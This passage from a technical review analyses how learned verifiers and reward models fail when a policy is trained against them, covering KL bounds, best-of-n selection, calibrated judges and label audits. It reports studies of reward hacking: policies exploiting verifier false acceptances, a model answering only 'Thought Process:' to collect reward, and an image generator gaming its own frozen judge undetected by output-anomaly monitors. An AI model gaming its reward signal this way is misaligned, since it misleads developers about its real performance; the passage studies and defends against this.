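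*Variation in Verification* controls for the choice of problem, but its generators also differ in length, style and model family. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer and may have learned some of the same errors, which would make the first more likely to accept the second's mistakes. Wrong answer keys could also affect the results. If 1% of the keys are wrong, correct solutions make up about 1% of the apparent mistakes from a generator that is truly wrong half the time, but about 19% from one that is truly wrong 4% of the time. The study would count a verifier as wrong for accepting those solutions.

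Results for newer generators show the same pattern but have more confounds. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compares seven models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4, on five benchmarks with three language models as raters. The most accurate generators tended to be among the hardest to judge, and the difference was mostly in their wrong answers. Those wrong answers probably came from harder questions, so the comparison doesn't separate generator strength from question difficulty.

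In *Aletheia*, the problems and the length of the programs changed along with the generator. The share of correct programs stayed the same, because every list has exactly one correct program. But the problems on which a strong generator fails most of the tests are probably harder than average, which could explain some of the 5-point drop.

Developers can avoid these confounds by varying the training data and testing on a single generator, which makes the test equally difficult for both verifiers. *PRM-BAS* (2025) does this with step verifiers that score reasoning about images. One verifier was trained on solutions by Qwen2-VL-7B and the other on solutions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When both scored solutions by Qwen2-VL-7B, the verifier trained on that model's solutions did significantly better. This is the most direct evidence here that training on another policy's outputs lowers accuracy, although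 the two training sets may have differed in quality. Step labels are also often based on a policy's success rate, so the labels may have changed along with the inputs.

A verifier can still be useful after such a loss. The full *PRM-BAS* verifier, trained on solutions from both models, improved the results of four models that played no part in its training. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that choose actions in an environment. A small fine-tuned verifier raised the success rate of Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, a model about 20 times its size, from 30% to 38%, although it had never trained with that model. In the paper's tests with a smaller policy, a model of the verifier's size without fine-tuning gave no meaningful improvement. These gains don't show that the verifiers' error rates stayed the same, because a verifier only has to choose better than chance to help.

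## Allowing for a policy trained against the verifier

In nearly all of those comparisons, the verifier was not used to train the generators it judged. When a verifier's scores are used as the reward, the change in the output distribution is still covariate shift, but the importance weight w now depends on the score. The outputs that gain weight therefore include some that the verifier wrongly accepts.

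### Weights that rise with the score

Let s(x) be the verifier's score for x, between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning commonly maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

E_Q[s] − β KL(Q||P)

Here training starts from the old policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best Q, define

Q*(x) = P(x) exp(s(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives s(x) = β log(Q*(x)/P(x)) + β log Z, and substituting this into the objective turns it into

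β log Z − β KL(Q||Q*)

Only the second term depends on Q, and it is zero when Q = Q* and negative otherwise. The best policy is therefore the old one tilted towards high scores, with weights

w(x) = exp(s(x)/β) / Z

Training changes the solutions and not the problems, so the formula applies to each problem separately, with its own Z.

Wrong solutions can become much more common even if the verifier scores them only slightly higher than correct ones. Suppose 99% of the old policy's solutions to a problem are correct and score 0.94, while the other 1% are wrong and score 0.99. The tilt multiplies the odds of a wrong solution by exp(0.05/β). The share of wrong solutions rises to 2.7% with β = 0.05, 60% with β = 0.01, and 99.6% with β = 0.005.

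The KL divergence limits this damage. If the verifier misjudges 1% of the old solutions, and these make up a share q of the current ones, then

KL(Q||P) ≥ q ln(q/0.01) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.99)

For the running example, this bound allows an error of up to 36% at 1 nat and 77% at 3 nats. At 10 nats it allows 100%, since 4.6 nats are enough for the current distribution to consist entirely of mistakes. The earlier bound of 27% at 1 nat was lower because it assumed that log w is normally distributed, which is a poor assumption for a policy trained against the verifier. The tilted policy above reaches the new bound exactly, because it multiplies the probability of every overscored solution by one factor and the probability of every other solution by another.

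If the verifier only accepts or rejects, replacing a correct solution with an incorrect one that the verifier accepts doesn't increase the policy's reward. Suppose 60% of the old policy's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts all of them along with 2.5% of the incorrect ones. Its error rate is then 1%. If every problem has this same mixture, and training continues until the verifier accepts every solution the policy produces, false acceptances rise from 1% of solutions to 1.6%. The danger comes from problems where the policy has no correct solutions to reinforce.

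But suppose the old policy always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the others. On the unsolved problems, only false acceptances earn any reward, so training makes them 40 times as common and the verifier's error rises to 40%. The drift is only 1.5 nats. The sharper form of the Cauchy–Schwarz bound gives 40.3%, so it is nearly tight here. The policy still solves 60% of the problems, but the verifier no longer detects its failures.

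### Choosing the best of n candidates

Selection produces similar weights without any training. Suppose a system samples n solutions to a problem from the old policy and returns the one with the highest score. Let F(x) be the share of the old policy's solutions to that problem that score lower than x, and ignore ties. The system returns x if one of the n candidates is x and the other n − 1 all score lower, so

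w(x) = n F(x)^(n−1)

The weight is at most n, and it reaches n only for the highest-scoring solutions. If the verifier overscores 1% of solutions, these can therefore make up at most 16% of what the system returns at n = 16. If the overscored solutions all rank above the rest, the system returns one whenever the candidates include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^16, or 14.9%.

| Candidates n | KL divergence in nats | Largest weight × 1% | Share returned if overscored solutions all rank top |
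|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 4% | 3.9% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 16% | 14.9% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 64% | 47% |
| 400 | 5.0 | over 100% | 98% |

The KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n regardless of which solutions the verifier overscores. If the overscored 1% were spread evenly over the ranking, they would make up 1% of the returned solutions for every n, and if they all ranked at the bottom, their share would be practically zero. Drift unrelated to the score rarely comes near the worst case for its size, but selection by score can come within about a percentage point of it at n = 16. The last column also assumes that 1% of solutions are overscored on every problem. If the rate were 10% on a tenth of the problems and zero on the rest, the share at n = 16 would be 8%.

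Developers can estimate the error of a best-of-n system from old labels, because no weight exceeds n and the old policy wrote all the candidates. They need several unlabelled solutions to each problem to estimate F, and they then weight each labelled solution by nF^(n−1). The effective sample size is (2n − 1)/n² of the original, so 2,000 held-out labels are equivalent to about 240 at n = 16 and 62 at n = 64. If the true error at n = 16 is 15%, the standard error is roughly 3 points. This estimate is rough but sufficient to show that a verifier with a 1% error on ordinary solutions has a much higher error on the solutions users see.

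### Which results still hold

The average of w is 1, so the weighting identity can be rewritten as

err_Q(h) = err_P(h) + Cov_P(w, e)

where the last term is the covariance of w and e over the old outputs, meaning the average of (w − 1)(e − err_P(h)). If the drift has no connection with the verifier's mistakes, the covariance is probably close to zero and the old error rate is a reasonable guess at the new one. Training against the verifier creates a connection. False acceptances have high scores and push the covariance up, while false rejections have low scores and push it down.

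The total error can therefore fall if most of a verifier's errors are false rejections. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of incorrect responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, though the incorrect responses were artificial corruptions. If half the responses to each problem are correct, the reward model's error is 20.6%. Training a policy until the reward model accepts everything would reduce that error to 3.2%, as long as training only changed how often the policy wrote each of its existing responses. Training would also make the policy less likely to write correct responses that the reward model rejects.

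The main results from earlier sections apply to a fixed verifier as follows.

| Result | After training against the verifier |
|---|---|
| Weighting identity | Holds if the old policy covers the current one, but the estimate is noisier because mistakes have large weights |
| Bounds from the largest weight or the second moment | Hold, and the true error may be close to them |
| Divergence bound of Ben-David and colleagues | Holds, but λ still depends on unknown labels |
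| Rejectron's limit on errors | Holds for the policy whose outputs built the refusal rule, but not after further training against that rule |
| Critic bound of Rosenfeld and Garg | Holds only if the critic looks at least as bad for the verifier as the truth, which is now doubtful |
| Using err_P(h) as an estimate of err_Q(h) | Fails |

The bounds from w and from the domain divergence do not require Q to be independent of the verifier's mistakes. People assume independence when they use the old error rate as an estimate, or when they dismiss a bound as pessimistic because its worst case would require an unlucky coincidence. Training the policy on the verifier's scores can produce that worst case without any coincidence.

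Estimates from samples also require that the labels played no part in choosing Q. If developers save 50 checkpoints and keep the one with the highest verifier score, weighted estimates from held-out labels remain valid. But if they keep the checkpoint with the lowest estimated error on those labels, that estimate will tend to be too low.

The results also assume that the verifier doesn't change. If the policy and the verifier share trainable weights, each policy update changes e(x), so a bound computed for the original verifier no longer applies to the one in use.

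### Low error and high regret

A policy's regret is how much less true reward it earns than the best available policy. A low error on P doesn't guarantee low regret. Suppose that, on every problem, a share ε of the old policy's solutions are wrong but get the highest score, and the verifier judges everything else correctly. Its error on P is ε, which can be arbitrarily small, but the policy that maximises the score writes only those wrong solutions and has zero accuracy.

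A KL penalty makes some guarantee possible. With scores between 0 and 1, no weight in the tilted policy exceeds exp(1/β), and so

err_Q(h) ≤ exp(1/β) × err_P(h)

To keep a 1% error below 5%, β must be at least 0.62. But the same penalty limits improvement, because the odds of a correct solution also can't rise by more than a factor of 5. A policy that solves a problem 30% of the time could reach at most 68%, and one that solves it 1% of the time could reach at most 4.8%. Weaker penalties allow more learning, but the guarantee soon becomes too loose to be useful. At β = 0.1, the factor exp(1/β) is about 22,000.

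*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses this trade-off for a reward model that must learn which features matter. The inputs are lists of normally distributed numbers, and the true reward depends on a single hidden direction, meaning one weighted sum of those numbers. A two-layer network first learns the direction and then fits the reward along it. Both stages give more weight to high-reward examples, because the tilted policy will produce more of them.

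Higuchi and colleagues bound the gap in true reward between the policy tilted by the learned reward and a target policy tilted by the true one. Lowering the temperature β moves the policy toward high rewards but also magnifies the learned model's errors there, so only some temperatures keep the gap small. This range of temperatures is narrower when the training weights come from an earlier, imperfect reward model instead of the labels. They also show that the temperature used to learn the features needn't match the one used for the final policy. Too low a temperature early in training would concentrate the network on a few misleading examples, but the temperature can safely be lowered once the network has found the direction.

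The proofs assume a particular form of reward and a perfect policy optimiser, so they can't be used to choose a safe value of β for a language model. They do show why a verifier with lower error on the old outputs may not be a better reward. If its highest-scoring mistakes remain, strong optimisation produces almost the same policy as before.

### Guarantees that hold for every policy

Another option is a verifier whose guarantee doesn't depend on how the policy writes its solutions. Balcan and colleagues (2025) compare a simple verifier, which has low error on reasoning from one fixed distribution, with a trustable verifier, which on most problems accepts no faulty reasoning, regardless of who wrote it or how many attempts they made.

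For a simple verifier, it is enough to have

(1/ε) × (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

labelled solutions for an error of at most ε with a failure probability of at most δ. With 1,000 verifiers, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, that is about 990 solutions. The labels must identify the first faulty step, and H must contain a perfect verifier. The guarantee ends when the policy starts revising its solutions in response to the verdicts.

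The same formula applies to trustable verifiers, with the number of problems in place of the number of solutions. The training data must contain every solution that counts as correct for each training problem, and the set of possible reasoning steps must be finite. Balcan and colleagues arrange the correct solutions to a problem as a tree and create a negative example for every step that leaves it. Every faulty solution leaves the tree at some step, so a verifier that rejects all of these steps rejects every faulty solution to that problem.

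With ε = 1%, at most 1% of new problems can have any false acceptance or false rejection, if they come from the same distribution as the training problems. A policy trained against the verifier could exploit that 1% completely, but it couldn't make those problems more common. In the earlier example, a verifier with 1% error on the old solutions had exploitable mistakes on 40% of the problems.

The drawback is the amount of training data required. If each problem has one correct 20-step solution, each step is 25 tokens long, and each token has only two possible values, there are 671 million single-step departures per problem. Real vocabularies contain many thousands of tokens, so the actual number is far larger. The verifier also rejects any valid solution missing from the reference set.

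If each problem has only one correct solution, a trustable verifier that checks each step can also be used to solve the problem. One can try possible next steps until the verifier accepts one, and repeat for each later step. Learning such a verifier is therefore as hard as learning to solve the problems, at least when there are few enough possible steps to try them all.

Nobody could list every correct solution to most mathematics problems. Balcan and colleagues also consider training data with one random correct solution per problem. Their algorithm keeps every verifier in H that accepts all the training solutions, and accepts a new solution only if all of those verifiers do. The perfect verifier is always among them, so the algorithm never accepts faulty reasoning on any problem. With the same H and δ as before, about 696,000 training examples are enough for it to accept at least 90% of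 correct solutions on 99% of problems.

The number grows in proportion to |H| rather than to log |H|, and without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid this. The proof uses a single problem whose possible solutions fall into, say, 1,000 groups. One unknown group is wrong, and each verifier in H rejects a different group. After 250 correct examples, at least 750 groups remain unseen. A verifier that accepts half the correct solutions must accept at least 250 of these unseen groups, so it accepts the wrong one with probability at least 1/3.

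For a neural network, |H| is so large that a training set proportional to it is impractical. The required size is again proportional to log |H| if H is closed under intersection, meaning that for any two verifiers in H, the verifier that accepts only the solutions both accept is also in H. This holds, for example, if each verifier has a list of permitted axioms and accepts any solution that uses only those axioms. With n axioms, the training set then grows in proportion to n instead of 2ⁿ. A large language model seems unlikely to meet that condition, so for now trustable verification mainly describes what a safe training reward would require.

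### A frozen judge and a calibrated judge

Experiments on policies trained against a fixed judge have had very different results. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* trained Scale-RAE, an image generator that can also interpret images, on scores from a frozen copy of its own image-understanding component. The frozen copy judged whether each image matched its prompt. The paper also compared these scores with those from a panel of three outside reward models.

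The rank correlation between the judge and the panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18 by the time the KL divergence reached about 12 nats. With all five random seeds, the judge's scores rose while the panel's fell. Scores on GenEval, which tests whether images match their prompts, fell by 7.6 points. Some of the drop in correlation may be an artefact, since correlations tend to shrink when all the outputs have similarly high scores, but this effect can't explain the falling panel scores or the benchmark result.

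The trained policy's images stayed within the original model's usual range. Their distance from that model's typical outputs ended at 0.345, and 95% of the model's own images fall below 0.414. They also remained varied, and many were coherent pictures with a wrong detail, such as a van where the prompt asked for a truck. Best-of-n selection shows how this can happen. It returns only solutions that the old policy wrote, so none looks unfamiliar, but the overscored ones are much more common. A monitor that looks for strange outputs would probably miss the problem.

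Penalising KL divergence didn't solve it either. With penalties weak enough to allow the desired gain in the judge's score, the panel's scores still fell by about three times the tolerated amount. Stronger penalties suppressed learning. The researchers then tried a judge frozen after 250 training steps. With that judge alone, training lowered the GenEval score from 0.495 to 0.449. When the outside panel's scores replaced the judge's for one image in 16, the score rose to 0.544.

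In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report a much better outcome for mathematics. Their judge has 26 billion parameters and gives the probability that a final answer is correct, without ever having access to the right answers. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, froze it, and used it to train a Qwen3 policy with 1.7 billion parameters for 100 steps of 256 solutions each.

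The judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout the run, so there was no sign that the policy had learned to exploit the judge. The calibration error over all 25,600 solutions was 0.074. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained with the answer key. Random rewards raised accuracy by 0.65 points, which was within the noise.

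Careful calibration is probably not the main reason this run went well. Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained a policy against an ordinary language-model judge with the same 27-billion-parameter base model. The policy did not exploit either judge, even though the ordinary judge's calibration error was nearly twice as high, at 0.141. The ordinary judge's scores also stayed below the true accuracy, by 0.09 to 0.13, and training against it raised the MATH500 score to 75.5%.

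Several differences between the two studies could explain the contrast. The maths policy was about a fifteenth the size of its judge, whereas the image generator's judge was part of the generator. A maths answer is right or wrong, and on most problems the policy could earn reward by answering correctly. Whether an image matches a prompt is less definite, and the outside panel consists of learned models that make their own mistakes.

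The maths run was also short. Its KL coefficient of 0.001 would allow enormous weights if training continued to the optimum, so the penalty can't have kept the policy from exploiting the verifier. The image study's test of repeated updating lasted 10,000 steps, though its steps aren't equivalent to the maths run's. Agnihotri and Kapoor describe how the policy changed by reporting its accuracy and the length of its answers, which grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens. Neither measure can be converted into nats. A developer whose policy has drifted by 10 nats is closer to the image study on the only available scale.

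The maths study is also limited because it used one random seed and one small policy, and because the researchers work for the company that built the judge. When they trained the policy only on 1,758 problems that it mostly failed, the judge became overconfident, giving an average probability of 0.28 to answers that were right 17% of the time. The share of wrong answers it accepted stayed at 9–10% during that run, which suggests the overconfidence came from the difficulty of the problems and not from the policy learning to exploit the judge. But false acceptances make up a large part of the available reward on such problems, so the policy could have learned to exploit the judge in a longer run.

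### When the verifier learns as well

PRIME updates its reward model during training, and *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares this with keeping the model fixed. The researchers first trained a step-level reward model on 500,000 extra examples from Llama and Qwen models, then measured how well it distinguished correct from incorrect solutions as the policy trained. The fixed version's accuracy started high and gradually fell, while versions that kept learning from the policy's current solutions became more accurate.

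The decline happened even though the reward also included an exact check of the final answer, which gave the policy an incentive to actually solve the problems. Cui and colleagues attribute it to distribution shift. If the decline had come from solutions becoming harder to judge as the policy improved, the updated versions should have declined too. The policies differed between the two kinds of run, so the comparison doesn't settle how much of the decline came from exploitation. A reward model trained only on the policy's solutions gave better results than the one first trained on 500,000 examples.

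The updates worked because each had correct labels, from answer keys for mathematics and unit tests for code. The image study updated its judge after every 2,000 steps on the policy's current images, but used the judge's own labels, so the updates covered the new images without correcting the judge's errors. Agreement with the panel recovered briefly after each update, but each recovery was weaker than the last, with the peak falling from 0.50 to 0.19.

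Sharing weights between the policy and the judge made the judge less accurate. In the image study, the researchers kept 300 pairs of good and bad images from before training and tested how often a judge ranked the good one higher. The frozen judge did so 81% of the time throughout training. A judge that shared trainable weights with the generator fell to 63%, although the training did not deliberately change its scoring.

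### Errors that the policy can reach

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. The most important question is whether the policy can learn to trigger a false acceptance. Errors that occur at random mostly slow learning down. If a verifier accepts incorrect outputs with probability a and rejects correct ones with probability b, independently of anything else about the output, its average score is

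a + (1 − a − b) × y

where y is the correctness label. As long as a + b is below 1, correct outputs still earn more on average, so training moves in the right direction with a weaker signal. In one experiment they cite, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72% on MATH500, compared with 76% without the errors. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed, so tolerance varies between models.

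Errors that the policy can trigger are far more damaging. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic tasks with deliberately flawed checkers. A flaw that rewarded the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. With a flaw that rewarded opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it, because the advantage was too small. The loss of accuracy depended on the product of how much extra reward the trigger earned and how often the policy initially used it.

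Natural flaws can have the same effect. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that learned to answer almost every question with just "Thought Process:", because its judge accepted that. With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Inadequate unit tests inflated the rewards of a policy trained on code, but its accuracy on separate tests didn't suffer, because it had not learned to exploit the inadequate ones.

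A learned verifier that gives the same verdict every time it reads a text has no random errors. Its mistakes behave like random ones only if the policy never finds what they have in common. The formula for the tilted policy describes the result of perfect optimisation, in which even the rarest overscored output gets its full weight. Actual training reinforces only what the policy samples. An output with a probability of 0.00001 would appear on average 0.26 times in the 25,600 solutions of the calibrated-judge run, and about six times in the 600,000 of PRIME's main run. It could appear more often if training first made similar outputs more common. A short run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a longer run would also be free of it.

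The survey's evidence is narrower than its 58 studies might suggest. Of the 46 that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and several of the main results come from a single seed or a single pairing of policy and judge. Gupta and Joshi also note that nearly all the error rates were measured on fixed sets of outputs, and that no study has directly measured how many exploitable errors those measurements miss during reinforcement learning.

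The developers of the imaginary verifier need to know what rewarded each checkpoint during training. If the reward came from an exact answer checker, the drift had no direct connection with the verifier's scores, though the verifier may still be worse at judging the new solutions. If the reward came from this verifier, they should take the limits of 36% at 1 nat and 77% at 3 nats seriously. Training against a different learned judge doesn't fully separate the drift from the verifier's errors, because judges often share mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the errors of nine leading judges were so correlated that the nine together were worth about two independent votes. If any learned model supplied the reward, the developers should look hardest at accepted solutions to problems the old policy almost never solved, because false acceptances may have been the only source of reward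 on those problems.

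## Auditing the verifier with fresh labels

Fresh labels are graders' marks on outputs that the current policy has just written. The share of these outputs that the verifier misjudges is a direct estimate of err_Q(h), with no weights, no coverage assumption and no unknown λ. To come within r of an error rate p 95% of the time, the developers need roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/r²

Suppose the verifier's error on a checkpoint has risen to 10%, and the goal is to measure it to within 2 percentage points. If log w is normally distributed and the verifier's mistakes have typical weights, the options compare as follows.

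| Labels | Number needed |
|---|---|
| Fresh, at any drift | about 860 |
| Old and reweighted, 1 nat | about 6,400 |
| Old and reweighted, 3 nats | about 350,000 |
| Old and reweighted, 10 nats | about 420 billion |

Checking that the error is below some limit takes fewer labels. For a limit of 5%, the developers can label 153 solutions and keep the verifier if it misjudges at most three. A verifier with an error of 5% or more passes this test at most 5% of the time. A verifier whose error is still 1% passes 93% of the time, and one with an error of 10% almost never passes.

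These numbers apply when the audit labels one solution per problem. If it labels ten per problem, and the verifier's mistakes on solutions to the same problem have a correlation of 0.5, then 860 labels give only about as much precision as 160 independent ones.

### Using old labels for validation

When drift is small, held-out old labels can replace some of the fresh ones. Importance-weighted validation does this by applying the weighting identity to the old labels. At 1 nat, 2,000 held-out labels are about as informative as 270 fresh ones, so the developers could buy 590 fresh labels instead of 860 and average the old-label and fresh-label estimates with weights proportional to 270 and 590. At 3 nats, the same 2,000 labels are as informative as five fresh ones.

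The developers should compare the two estimates before averaging them. Suppose the weighted old labels give an error of 1%, with a standard error of 0.6 points, and the verifier misjudges nine of 153 fresh solutions, or 5.9%. The gap is about two and a half standard errors. Either the graders have changed their standards or the checkpoint produces kinds of solutions that the old sample lacks. In both cases, the developers should rely on the fresh labels alone.

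Landesberg and Narayan tried to make old labels more useful by stabilising the weights. They replaced each raw weight with one that depends only on a judge's score. One candidate set of weights rises with the score, another falls and a third is constant, and the method picks the mixture that gives the least variable estimate. This is the smoothing that left the rankings no better than chance. To explain the failure, they prove a lower limit on the standard error of a weighted estimate:

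standard error ≥ (σα/√(βn)) × √(1 + χ²)

Here α and β are the shares of the new and old policies' responses that fall in a region typical of the new policy, σ is the smallest standard deviation of the label for any response in that region, and χ² measures how uneven the weights are inside it. The region was chosen to contain 90% of the new policy's responses. It contained 19% of the old policy's responses when the new policy was a larger model, and 49% when only the system prompt had changed. The estimated inflation of the standard error was 24 times in the first case and 61 times in the second.

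They attribute the inflation to poor coverage, but α/√β is only about 2 for the larger model, so most of it must come from uneven weights inside the region. The bound also doesn't help with mathematics problems whose labels are certain, because σ is then zero even though the estimate can still be very noisy.

### Training on old and new labels together

The developers can also use new labels to retrain the verifier. Ben-David and colleagues analyse a learner that minimises a mixture of the two error rates:

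α × (error on new labels) + (1 − α) × (error on old labels)

Leaving out constants, they bound the learner's excess error on Q by

2B √(α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β)) + 2(1 − α)A

β is the share of the labels that are new. B is roughly √(d/m), where m is the total number of labels and d is the VC dimension of the class. A is the sum of half the domain divergence, λ and a sampling correction. The first term is smallest when α = β, which counts every label equally. The second term shrinks as α rises, because the learner depends less on labels from the wrong distribution.

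The best α depends on the ratio D² = d/A². If there are at least D² new labels, the best α is 1, and the learner should ignore the old labels however many there are. Otherwise it is the smaller of 1 and

β × (1 + m_old/√(D²(m_old + m_new) − m_old m_new))

For a linear classifier with d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, D² is about 3,130. With 10,000 old labels and 860 new ones, the best α is 0.24, so each new label should count 3.6 times as much as an old one. With 2,500 new labels instead of 860, the best α is 0.73, and each new label should count 11 times as much as an old one.

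In the experiments with Amazon reviews, the α that minimised an approximate version of the bound also gave a low test error. The formula is less useful for a large neural network. If d is in the billions, D² is too, and the formula weights all labels almost equally whatever the drift. Training with several values of α and comparing the results on held-out fresh labels would be better. The final audit then needs labels that were not used to choose α.

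### Calibrating a cheap judge

Landesberg and Narayan had more success when they generated new responses instead of reweighting old ones. Their method, Causal Judge Evaluation, estimates a policy's average quality from a cheap judge and a small number of expensive labels:

1. Buy labels for a random subset of the old policy's responses.
2. Fit a curve f, which never decreases, from the judge's score to the expected label. An optional earlier step also uses response length, because judges often favour long answers.
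3. Have the judge score the new policy's responses, and average f over them.
4. If some of the evaluated responses have labels, add the average of (label − f) over those.

In the experiment, GPT-5 supplied the expensive labels and GPT-4.1 nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much, was the judge. The researchers evaluated the same policies as in their drift measurements, varying the number of prompts from 500 to about 5,000 and the labelled share from 5% to 100%, with 50 random seeds for each combination.

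Calibration modestly improved the ranking of the policies and greatly improved the estimates of their quality. Across all the combinations, the method ranked 94% of pairs correctly when it included length, compared with 91% for raw scores. Without length, it reduced the typical error in estimated quality from 0.083 to 0.022. The usual 95% confidence intervals around the raw scores never contained the true value, while intervals that allowed for uncertainty in f contained it about 95% of the time. With labels for 5% of about 5,000 responses, the method ranked 99% of pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything.

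Landesberg and Narayan recommend labelling 50 to 200 of a new policy's responses before reusing f for that policy, and testing whether the average of (label − f) is zero. If it isn't, they recommend recalibrating or refusing to report a quality level. Only the deliberately bad policy failed this test, because of the 0.31 overestimate described earlier. In a separate test on code, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own programs by 0.065 on average, so a model that judges its own work needs this check too.

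Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If individual gaps have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 100 gaps has a standard error of 0.02, so the test would easily detect a bias of 0.31 but would usually miss one of 0.03. The test also checks only the average gap. A verifier that falsely accepts 10% of all solutions and falsely rejects another 10% would pass because it estimates the policy's accuracy perfectly, but its 20% error rate would make it a poor filter.

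Calibration also depends on how often the old policy succeeded. When the researchers changed the share of positive labels in the calibration data from about 51% to 30% or 70%, the estimates were off by 0.14. A correction based on the judge's error rates for each class, like the earlier label-shift calculation, stayed within 0.01. But when the shares matched, its typical error was more than three times that of calibration. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) similarly assumes that the judge it uses to compare two models is equally accurate on both models' outputs.

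Step 4 can reduce the number of labels an audit needs, even if f is poor. The developers predict the verifier's mistakes on thousands of unlabelled solutions, then correct the average prediction using fresh labels on a random sample. If the predictions explain 30% of the variance in the mistakes, about 600 labels give as precise an estimate as 860 would without them. Even if the predictions explain none of the variance, the correction still removes their bias.

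### When a better policy makes the audit worse

An audit can go wrong even when every label is correct. Cieślak and Łubiński consider tasks in which success requires two conditions, F and M, and a verifier that checks only F. They measure the verifier by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

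Every failure either breaks F or satisfies F and breaks only M. Let q be the share of failures that satisfy F. Drawing the failure first gives

AUC = (1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross

A_own is the AUC for successes against outputs that break F, which are the failures the verifier is supposed to catch. A_cross is the AUC for successes against outputs that break only M. A perfect checker of F has A_own = 1. It gives the same score to every output that satisfies F, so A_cross = ½ and

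AUC = (1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2

As the policy learns to satisfy F, almost all its remaining failures break only M, so q approaches 1 and the perfect checker's AUC falls towards chance.

Cieślak and Łubiński observed this with a Qwen model that proposed rocket-engine designs. F required a design to be printable and fit the available space, and M required its mass to be close to a target. Preference training raised the share of designs satisfying F from 26% to 87%, and the share satisfying both conditions from 2.6% to 9.5%. The table also includes the GSM8K experiment described earlier, where F required the prescribed box and M required the right answer.

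| Policy | q | AUC of a perfect checker | AUC of the learned checker | A_own of the learned checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine, before training | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Engine, after training | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| GSM8K, before training | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| GSM8K, after training | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

The learned engine checker still separated successes from designs that broke F, even though it seemed to have become useless. In later engine runs with more training pairs or a larger model, A_own was between 0.94 and 0.99.

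The AUC and q alone don't determine A_own. With q = 0.97 and an AUC of 0.51, A_own could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on A_cross. The full range is possible whenever q is at least as large as both the AUC and 1 − AUC.

The audit can also rank the worse of two checkers higher. On one set of engine designs, the learned checker had A_own = 0.966 and A_cross = 0.519, while the perfect checker had 1 and 0.5. The learned checker scores 0.034 lower than the perfect one on its own failures and 0.019 higher on the others, so it gets the higher AUC once q exceeds 0.034/(0.034 + 0.019), or 0.64. At the measured q of 0.97, the learned checker scored 0.532 and the perfect checker 0.515. On GSM8K, the control, the learned checker had an A_cross of 0.489. Because this is below ½, the formula predicts no reversal at any q, and the perfect checker did score higher.

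### Retraining after a misleading audit

A team that sees an AUC of 0.51 will probably retrain the verifier on the new policy's outputs. Cieślak and Łubiński tested the consequences on a third task, in which language models chose settings for a program that detects heartbeats in ECG recordings. F required the program to be valid and stay within limits on delay, computation and memory, and M required accurate detection.

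They trained two verifiers of F on outputs from a Llama model and two on outputs from a Phi model, using a small neural network and boosted decision trees in each case. All four were perfect or very nearly perfect on the original models' outputs. Preference training then removed most outputs that broke F. Among sets of 16 candidates that included both successes and failures, the share with no violation of F rose from 13% to 100% for Llama and from 36% to 64–72% for Phi.

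The researchers continued training the verifiers on these new outputs in three ways. The table gives each verifier's AUC for F itself, measured on the original models' outputs for people whose recordings the retraining didn't use.

| Retraining data | Llama, network | Llama, trees | Phi, network | Phi, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| New outputs, labels for overall success | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
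| New outputs, labels for F | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| New and original outputs, labels for F | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Labels for overall success are wrong for this verifier because they mark a program as bad when it meets every limit but detects heartbeats poorly. Training on them made all four verifiers worse. Labels for F are correct, but the new outputs contained few or no violations to learn from. Training on these labels made one verifier much worse and barely changed the other three, so a lack of violations is a risk but doesn't always cause harm. Adding an equal number of the original models' outputs prevented the damage in every case.

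Retraining on labels for overall success also lowered the AUC by 0.29 to 0.51 on outputs from a Gemma model that played no part in the retraining. When the damaged verifiers helped choose among 16 candidates, the share of choices that broke F rose by 1 to 6 percentage points, and the share of successes fell by 2 to 6. Retraining raised the audit score in two cases and lowered it in two. The retrained verifiers were all small and checked an exact rule, and none was a language model.

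The repair is to audit a checker of F against labels for F, using outputs that break F. With q = 0.97, a random sample of failures must include about 3,300 to contain 100 that break F, so keeping a stock of old F violations takes less work. A random selection of old data may contain too few of them. In a test on Reddit comments, a classifier trained with only eight examples of the failure type it was meant to detect had an AUC of 0.545. Adding 80 random examples raised it to 0.550, and adding 80 examples of that failure type raised it to 0.606. Old failures show only whether the verifier still catches old mistakes, so new violations should be added to the stock too.

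### A procedure for the decision

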